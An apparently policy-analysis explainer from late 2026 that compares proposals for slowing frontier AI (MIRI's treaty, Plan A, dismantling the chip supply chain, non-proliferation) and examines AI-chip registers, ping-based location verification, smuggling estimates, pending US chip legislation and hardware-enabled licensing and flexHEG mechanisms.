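Plan A also leaves the world with far more computing power than it has today. In Forethought's critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that if the deal broke down and a government turned all of that compute to improving AI, other countries might have only days to respond. He also doubts that verification could be reliable enough if the cheating side had millions of expert-level AIs searching for flaws in it. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) takes the criticism seriously and suggests a version that would hold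 back capabilities mainly by limiting compute, which he says would be easier to enforce.

The scenario compares Plan A with four alternatives, summarized by the AI education company SmarterX. In Plan B, an American-led coalition confronts China. In Plan C, the United States uses its lead for strong safety regulation, and in Plan D it races ahead with light rules. Plan S, a global moratorium on AI development, is closest to MIRI's treaty. One of the scenario's writers called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

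### Restricting the supply

Governments could also restrict the chips themselves, and so worry less about how people use them. These restrictions could be mild. MIRI's draft lets its council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, and some American politicians want a moratorium on new data centres. A contributor to *AI 2040* has proposed leaving algorithmic research unrestricted but slowing it down by making compute scarce.

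Krueger goes furthest, proposing in April 2026 to dismantle the compute supply chain by eliminating existing advanced AI chips and closing the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back stray chips, perhaps at well above the market price. They would also check on one another, and might have to watch former industry employees to keep them from starting again in secret. Krueger thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to get other countries to join.

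He worries that if dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, governments may feel forced to monitor everyone's computers, or may panic after a disaster and bomb data centres. He thinks removing the hardware early would make both less likely. Inspectors would also no longer have to work out whether a data centre was training a model or only running one.

Dismantling the chips and factories would also make cheating slower. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that left their treaty might be able to build superintelligence quickly if the chips and factories were still in place. Without them, the country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, and others would have time to intervene. Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips, because they expect monitoring to work and do not want to lose the benefits of existing AI. The case for dismantling is therefore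 strongest for people who doubt that monitoring would work for long.

Krueger says that consumers would mainly lose AI, since phones and laptops have improved little in recent years. Whether that is true depends on which factories close. Most advanced logic dies go into products other than AI chips, so closing only the lines for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would do less damage, but would leave more of the industry for someone to rebuild from. Krueger does not say exactly which factories he would close, and a reader of his proposal asked whether he meant to shut TSMC entirely.

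The chips that governments failed to find would also matter more. One of Plan A's writers thought dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a hidden project with, say, 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, that project would have to compete with a huge legal AI industry, but in a world without legal AI chips it might have no competition and could spend years improving its algorithms while governments argued about how to restart development safely.

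### Denying chips to others

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the question of who holds the technology. Its non-proliferation policy treats advanced AI chips somewhat like the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Governments would license sales, track each chip's location, and send inspectors to confirm that buyers still have the chips they bought. New functions in the chips could report their location or stop them from working where they aren't authorized. Developers would also have to protect the weights of their most capable models from theft and build in safeguards against misuse.

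The policy sets no limit on the size of a training run. A company in good standing could train whatever its government allowed, and the leading powers could keep competing. The strategy relies on deterrence, including the threat of sabotage, to keep any of them from trying to dominate the others with AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that rivals would pause voluntarily, since the most hazardous capabilities are often the ones their militaries want.

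Non-proliferation is the easiest of these policies to begin. The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain and already restrict chip exports, so they could start without China's consent, although China also has reasons to keep such technology from terrorists. The policy would do much less to delay AGI, because by itself it slows only those who cannot get chips, and they are rarely the developers closest to building AGI. It could even weaken the case for restraint at home if governments came to believe that AI was dangerous only in the wrong hands.

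### The beliefs behind each choice

MIRI's treaty makes most sense to someone who thinks that alignment may take decades and that any capable AI lab, however careful, could cause a catastrophe. Plan A depends on people being able to safely contain expert-level AI and get useful alignment research from it before the deal collapses. Even so, its writers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 30%, according to ITmedia. Krueger's proposal suits someone who shares MIRI's fears but expects any system for monitoring chips to fail or turn into mass surveillance. Non-proliferation would be enough only if the main danger came from terrorists, thieves and hostile states, and if the leading developers could control what they build.

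MIRI's treaty and Plan A both need an agreement between the United States and China, and dismantling would almost certainly need one too. Such an agreement is a less remote prospect than when MIRI published its draft. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, though, as its title indicates, the meeting may not lead to a slowdown. Every plan requires governments to know who has the chips, so they can start finding out before they settle these disagreements.

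| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A | Dismantling | Non-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Large training runs; research that advances general AI | Models above a shared capability ceiling; AI work on unlicensed chips | Advanced AI chips and the factories that make them | Sales of chips to dangerous owners; theft of model weights |
| What stays legal | Running existing models; small training runs; AI for specific uses | Most uses of AI; rapid growth in compute; open research | Computing on older or less powerful hardware | Training by approved developers, at any size |
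| Thresholds | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | A ceiling that rises in steps, with a long stop at top-expert level | No precise line yet | No FLOP limit; rules apply to high-end chips |
| Who must agree | The US and China, then nearly all other states | The US and China, then most other states | The US and China, with the states that host the supply chain | The US and its allies, ideally with China |
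| What governments must build | Chip registers, inspection teams and a body to police research | Joint audits, secure data centres, monitoring devices and remote shutdown | Buyout and buyback schemes, and checks against rebuilding | Licensing records, inspections, location checks and stronger security for weights |

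## Tracing chips after they leave the factory

Chip designers know who first bought their chips, but the chips often change hands after that. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Emily Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Most of the AI chips that American companies sell abroad come from factories outside the United States, so American officials have few chances to intercept them.

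### Registers and inspections

A chip register would list each AI chip's serial number, owner and address, and owners would report every sale or move. As a first step, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that companies notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, whenever they export, re-export or resell a controlled chip. CNAS argues that BIS could require this under its existing powers.

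Anyone can copy a serial number from a label, so a register also needs an identity inside the chip. Nvidia gives each of its data-centre GPUs a digital certificate during manufacture, according to the Vietnamese report *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (CafeF, 2026). The chip signs messages with a secret key, and the certificate lets others check that the signature came from that chip.

Inspectors can check whether the register is complete by comparing it with factory records. If a factory made a chip that is neither registered nor scrapped, someone needs to look for it. Even small gaps matter. Plan A assumes that inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips, which would be about 300,000 of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, enough for a 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP.

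Inspectors don't have to count every chip at a site. They can pick serial numbers from the register at random and ask to see those chips. If a share *f* of the chips has gone, a sample of *n* chips will include at least one missing chip with a probability of about

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of a site's chips are missing, inspectors who check a random sample of 60 have a 95% chance of detecting it. If 1% are missing, they need to check about 300. The required sample is nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000, so large data centres need few checks for their size. Inspectors would also have to test the cryptographic identity of each chip they sample, because the owner could otherwise show them different chips with the right labels.

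BIS already visits some foreign buyers and uses trade data, intelligence and industry tips. American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters story published by Nation Thailand. They tracked only shipments already under investigation, so the trackers reveal little about the rest of the trade.

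### How many chips go missing

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. CNAS found relatively little smuggling in late 2023 but expected more, according to Epoch AI. *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That could be a third of the country's AI computing power. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined.

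The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, puts the figure for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman equates this to about 10% of China's AI training capacity, or 40% on the higher estimates.

The figures vary so much because researchers have to infer the total from detected smuggling. Indictments and news investigations have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers then use statistical models to estimate how much remains hidden. The total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is.

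Trade records capture only a small part of chip movements. C4ADS, an American nonprofit, traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips through countries including Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. It counted only shipments whose records named the chips, and some valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost.

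The researcher Will Depue found another kind of evidence in the AI models that Chinese companies publish. A model's weights start out as pseudorandom numbers, and the design of the GPU that generates them affects the pattern they form. Some of that pattern survives training. As Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports, Depue found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, in six models from four Chinese companies. The method also correctly identified the type of chip for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It can't show where the chips were, so the companies may have rented Blackwells abroad instead of smuggling them.

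In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

Chip enforcement looks less impressive when measured by penalties. In May, Fortune (2026) put BIS's penalties and forfeitures for semiconductor smuggling at nearly $420 million over twelve months. Most of that seems to have come from two cases that did not involve AI chips. BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence agreed to pay $95 million over chip design technology.

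Investigations can also take years. In 2024, American authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips (Khaleej Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US*, 2026). They suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. The Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Two years is a long time when enforcement is meant to delay AGI, because whoever has the chips can use them during that time.

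### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Location verification could reveal a diversion much sooner. The leading method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of "landmark" servers in data centres around the world. A check would work like this:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
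2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the register.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signal has to go there and back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

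Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Because part of the route might run through the air, a cautious inspector might use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, which gives a limit of 1,500 km.

In practice, signals take indirect routes, network equipment delays them, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Over fibre, each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the upper bound on the chip's distance. A chip 300 km from the server may take 10 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that the chip is within 1,000 km. Because delays can only make a chip seem farther away, a relay can't make a distant chip seem nearby. Someone who stole the chip's key could do so by putting the key in a device near the server.

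One server narrows the chip's location to a circle on the map. A second server gives another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. More servers shrink the area, especially if they are close to the chip and in different directions from it.

Regulators mainly need to know which country a chip is in, and how hard that is to establish depends on geography. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the Chinese island province to its north-east. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 12 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, because even light in a vacuum could not make the round trip in that time. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would have to get the reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China, which may be too little time for the chip to sign it.

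According to Kellerman, a start-up has already run a test that located an H100 to within 500 km by having it exchange signals with Google data centres around the world, using only publicly available products. That is accurate enough to tell Singapore from China, but not northern Vietnam from southern China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a purpose-built network to locate chips to within tens to hundreds of kilometres.

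The check needs no new hardware, so chip designers could use a software update to add it to many chips they have already sold. But smugglers have no reason to install the update, and a chip that is in storage, switched off or disconnected from the internet cannot respond. A chip that does not respond may be in China or waiting for repairs in Malaysia. The checks therefore work best alongside a register that shows which chips should have responded and who last owned them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* suggests on-site audits as an alternative for data centres that stay offline.

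### Comparing the methods

*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law review note, divides location methods into those that have the device report its own position, those that infer it from the surrounding network, and those that measure delay. A device could report its position using GPS, but people can fake GPS signals, and real ones often don't get through data-centre walls. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* said that methods based on radio or wireless networks would also need new components in the chip and maps of nearby transmitters.

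CSET published the most thorough comparison of tracing methods in autumn 2026, in a report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They argue that a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing checks (which CSET calls ping-based location verification) met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough. CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose any method that meets the criteria.

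The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about cost and smuggling. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. CSET still wants inspectors, mainly to follow up suspicious results, and warns that timing checks have serious limitations. It also says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, presented ping-based verification that autumn as one technical option, and El Español compares it to Apple's Find My service for lost phones.

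### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia introduced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Data-centre operators install an open-source program on their servers, which sends each GPU's power use, temperature, configuration and network delays to a service that Nvidia runs. The newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips also provide attestation, a signed statement that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia uses the readings, including network delays, to judge whether chips are where they should be.

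On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the tool is free and that customers can use it to prove to BIS where their chips are. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery. The company has not set a deadline or explained how it will verify locations during audits, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing.

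Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were as powerful as 2.5 H100s, together they would provide little more than 1% of the computing power that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia also earns its money from the customers it would have to report, so landmark servers controlled by someone else would make the results easier to trust.

### Objections to tracking

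Hoefer (2025) published *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* soon after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require tracking. He argued that real-time tracking would not be feasible at scale, would make chips less secure, and would burden honest companies without stopping smugglers.

Events have weakened the first objection. As late as March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has since required some of its customers to install tracking software, which makes it hard for the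 company to argue that tracking is impossible.

Hoefer was right, however, that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore may be serving an American company, or a Chinese one that rents it over the internet. A timing check can't distinguish between the two, so officials need the data centre's customer records.

Hoefer warned that beacons and "call home" features could expose chips to manipulation or attack, and that operators could disable location signals or route them through proxies. Proxies only add delay, so they don't defeat a timing check. Disabling the signal hides a chip's position, but inspectors then know which chip to ask about. Some critics compare tracking to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s proposal for a government back door in encryption. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that it does not require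 back doors or "kill switches", which disable a chip remotely.

Foreign buyers may still be uneasy. Kellerman points out that the US government could subpoena the location data, and DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a mandate would make American technology look like a tool of the government. This distrust could be a bigger obstacle to an agreement with China than the engineering, since Beijing would be unlikely to accept checks that only Washington controlled.

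The burden on honest companies looks modest. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of a timing system at under $1 million, roughly the price of 32 H100s. That figure probably excludes the work of investigating false alarms, and some of that work would fall on companies that had done nothing wrong. Hoefer would prefer better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud companies. These would also be useful, but they rely largely on paperwork, which smugglers have faked before.

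### American law in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed a tracking requirement but was close to doing so. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed on 3 December to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill. Scott was the last leader whose approval the bills needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

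- The **Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Companies would also have to report suspected diversion.
- The **AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and some other countries for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Lau and colleagues describe a recent draft as a permanent ban.
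- The **Match Act** would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. The United States would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies. Firms such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

The Chip Security Act refers to inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department could satisfy the law with software that CSET judged not secure enough to prove where a chip is. A determined smuggler might defeat it. Tracking also leaves out the chips that China makes for itself, because American companies cannot put their software on them. The Match Act deals with that gap.

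A scandal at Nvidia helped the bills advance. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after President Trump intervened. Lau and colleagues write that Huang's return strengthened the push for tighter controls. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had kept a similar measure out.

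Trump could still resist the bills, and Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* describes a possible showdown. VOA notes that if the bills are not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next one.

A Commerce Department rule on remote access has been in force since 19 November 2026. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based, or have parent companies, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to these data centres. Existing ones have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

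The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 1,980 × 8 = 15,840, so the limit is roughly 758 H100s. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier, that many chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's treaty in 38 days, but would need more than a century to reach 10^27. The rule therefore stops Chinese companies from renting enough chips in one place to train the largest models, but permits training runs that MIRI would forbid.

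Exporters must also keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia is starting to keep its own records, and that its trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports.

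The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority to control this. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited providing this service to Chinese companies since 2023, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expects to surprise many of the companies involved. The remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act would give the policy a firmer legal basis.

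Licensing decisions can matter as much as smuggling. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. By 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, almost twice the 450,000 that smugglers may have moved in two years. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said it stopped selling H200s to China. If all the approved chips had arrived, the government would have let far more chips into China than even perfect tracking could have kept out.

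The tracking bill also covers only exports, although most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. To limit training at home, or to show China that it was keeping an agreement, the US government would have to extend the register to American data centres.

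## Building limits into the chips

Under the Chip Security Act, officials could learn that a chip had been diverted but could not switch it off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out. Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

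That check would be a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to an AI chip that reports on its use or limits it. Location verification only reports, but engineers have also proposed mechanisms that limit use, such as expiring licences and a programmable processor sealed in with each chip.

### An operating licence, from issue to renewal

An operating licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of work or run for a fixed time. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design that works like this:

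1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to whoever issues licences. The issuer uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use it twice.
2. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into its circuits. A thief who took the chip apart would find no secret worth stealing.
3. If the signature is valid, the chip's allowance goes up. Each operation then reduces it.
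4. When the allowance reaches zero, essential parts of the chip stop working.
5. To keep the chip running, the owner sends a new random number and gets a new licence.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the licence to it on a physical drive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the issuer could attach conditions to renewal, such as requiring a report on how the chip has been used.

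Suppose a licence allows 10^21 FLOP, and an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. The licence would last

10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would use up a million of these licences. If it ran on 290,000 H100s for 100 days, each chip would need three renewals. The issuer could stop the run by refusing the first renewal, but not before the run was 29% complete. A licence for 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP would last only a day and give the issuer much tighter control, but a breakdown in the licensing system would then halt legitimate work within a day. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough for people to restore communications, perhaps several days.

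When a licence allows a set number of operations, an owner can save up the allowance by leaving the chip idle. Petrie's design limits this by resetting the allowance to zero whenever the chip loses power. Time-based licences avoid the problem but need a clock that the owner cannot tamper with.

A single checking circuit would be an obvious target, so Petrie would scatter thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each would control a small but essential function, such as routing data, and would need its own valid licence. To unlock the chip, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block takes up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

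### Turning a chip off from far away

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that only an expiring licence can reliably disable a chip remotely. The chip's owner could block a "kill switch" signal telling the chip to turn off, but a chip with an expiring licence stops working if no renewal arrives. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of licensing a "pause button" for AI development, since governments could use it on chips that companies had already installed.

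Plan A also includes remote shutdown. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that the technology might not be ready in time, and describes cruder kill switches as acceptable until it is.

### Approved software and slower links

On today's chips, a licence check would have to run in firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. An owner who could replace the firmware could remove the check. Secure boot prevents this by running only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Some chips also reject older versions, so nobody can reinstall one with a known flaw.

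The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers data centres that need very strong protection, extends signature checks to all code on the AI chips, including the small programs that carry out individual calculations. It also warns that harmless operations can leak data when combined, and suggests making the firmware check their order. These measures are meant to prevent theft of model weights, but the same checks could block unapproved training code. Researchers who write new code every day would probably find such checks much more burdensome than a monthly licence.

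Developers train large models on thousands of chips that exchange intermediate results at high speed. Capping the speed of links between groups of chips would make training much harder but leave enough capacity for short text requests and answers. H100s in the same server can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second, nearly 300 times the threshold of 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) per second in MIRI's treaty.

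To enforce the cap, each chip could encrypt its messages so that only approved chips could read them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, roughly estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. Link caps would be less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication. Developers might also build a system from separate modules that rarely exchange data, though Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse.

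### A programmable guard

Licences and link caps cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one of the same size. David Dalrymple proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, to make finer distinctions, and the British agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. Its two main components are a guarantee processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor is a small programmable chip that inspects the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip, and the enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone breaks in, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys and can also trigger a mechanism that destroys the AI chip.

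The guarantee processors on different chips would exchange signed receipts so that they could apply a rule to a whole training run. Suppose the rule limits total FLOP. One chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but if the first chip added the reported total to its own, it would count its 2,000 operations twice and get 5,000. The receipts therefore have to record where each piece of work came from. The processors could then certify that a model used less than the agreed limit without revealing the exact figure, or block any operation that would exceed the limit.

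Governments could change the rules through software updates. A chip would accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it, so no single government could rewrite the rules for everyone. A chip would stop working if its owner did not install updates regularly, perhaps every three months.

Dalrymple originally envisioned the devices enforcing the rules entirely by themselves, with no authority needing to know who owned a chip or where it was. In the ARIA study, he and his co-authors think this is probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip searching for flaws in software does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Early versions would also be too unproven to trust without inspections, and inspectors would need a register of chips.

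The study also considers a more modest version that would only certify what the chips had done and leave punishment to governments. This would give governments no new power to coerce owners, but a state willing to be caught could still break the rules.

### Lead times, costs and prototypes

The three ways to install these limits differ most in how soon they could work and how many existing chips they would reach.

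| | Firmware update | Add-on device | New silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Help from the companies that sign the firmware | A new network card or plug-in processor, plus an enclosure | Changes to the chip's design |
| Time until wide use | 2 to 4 years for a flexHEG, if it is easy to integrate | 2 to 4 years, if it is easy to integrate | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Cost | Programming and testing, but no new hardware | $10 million to $100 million to develop, plus a device for each server | Redesign, plus about 0.5% of the chip's area for Petrie's blocks |
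| Reach among chips already sold | Those with suitable security features whose owners install it | Those in servers that inspectors can get to | None |
| Main weakness | Relies on security that physical attacks may defeat | Easier to detach or feed false data | Arrives late |

Petrie and Aarne assume that chip designers would take one to four years to change all the leading designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for the most advanced AI development. If designers began in January 2027, the process would end between late 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a slower estimate for on-chip metering, in which development takes 18 months to four years and the chips take four more years to spread.

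Even then, the old chips would still exist, and a small fraction of them would be enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Governments would have to keep monitoring the old chips, fit them with add-on devices, or take them out of use. Baker and colleagues warn that chips with inadequate security may need replacing.

The add-on device is probably the best compromise. Petrie and Aarne favour a modified network card, because data travelling between servers passes through it and because companies other than the chip designer could make it. Their plan has four projects, which cover the enclosure, the processor, a way to record what the chips compute, and software to check the record against the rules. The projects would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Even if development cost $100 million, that is the price of about 3,200 H100s, so a government that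 wanted this technology could easily afford to develop it.

The enclosure may be the hardest part. In April 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware, and none was an AI chip. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let this out without leaving an opening for tools. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into even the best current enclosures, though nobody knows what this would cost per chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends aiming for enclosures that reveal tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals do, since perfect protection is unrealistic.

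Some of the technology needed already exists. H100s have counters for operations, memory use and data traffic, and Nvidia sells chips that can encrypt data and attest to their configuration. Engineers have built a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assessed 20 mechanisms in April 2026, found no working prototype of on-chip metering secure enough for governance. The H100's counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. They might be good enough for regulating cooperative domestic companies, but not for checking a rival state's compliance.

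Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished the biggest data centres of this decade. They estimated that new silicon would take one to four years, so it could have met that date only if designers had started soon after the study came out and finished towards the faster end of that range.

### Stolen keys and security holes

Hoefer's warning that tracking features could expose chips to attack applies even more strongly to features that can turn chips off. Anyone who stole the licensing keys could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys could eventually disable every chip. Petrie would require several parties to sign each licence, keep backup keys in different places and use separate keys for different batches of chips. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement action, though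 governments would have to agree on which parties.

A flaw in the signature method itself would be harder to fix, because Petrie's design builds the public keys and checking circuits into the silicon. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of security block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. That advice looks prudent now that AI companies have found weaknesses in cryptography in use today.

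These precautions reduce the danger, but a chip with a built-in off-switch can still fail in ways that an ordinary chip cannot. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous the AI would be without the switch. A certification-only flexHEG avoids most of the risk, because an attacker could falsify its reports but could not use it to shut down a data centre.

### Distrust of American chips

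China objected to such features before the United States had required any. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia was about to resume selling to China after an American ban. The agency said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The agency also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

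When China restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, experts suggested that it might want to support its own chipmakers or gain leverage in trade talks, as well as protect its security (BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026)). Better engineering would not remove the first two motives. But an off-switch that only the US government controlled would give China a good reason to buy chips elsewhere, and American controls would cover less of the world's computing power as China came to rely more on its own chips.

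Petrie and colleagues propose to make the designs open source and let each side take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match the designs. Rules would need signatures from several major states. These measures address the worry about secret features better than the worry about dependence. A government that joined would still have to accept that others could withhold permission for its chips to run, and it might refuse to use such chips in its military. A government with its own factories could also leave the agreement gradually by making chips without the controls.

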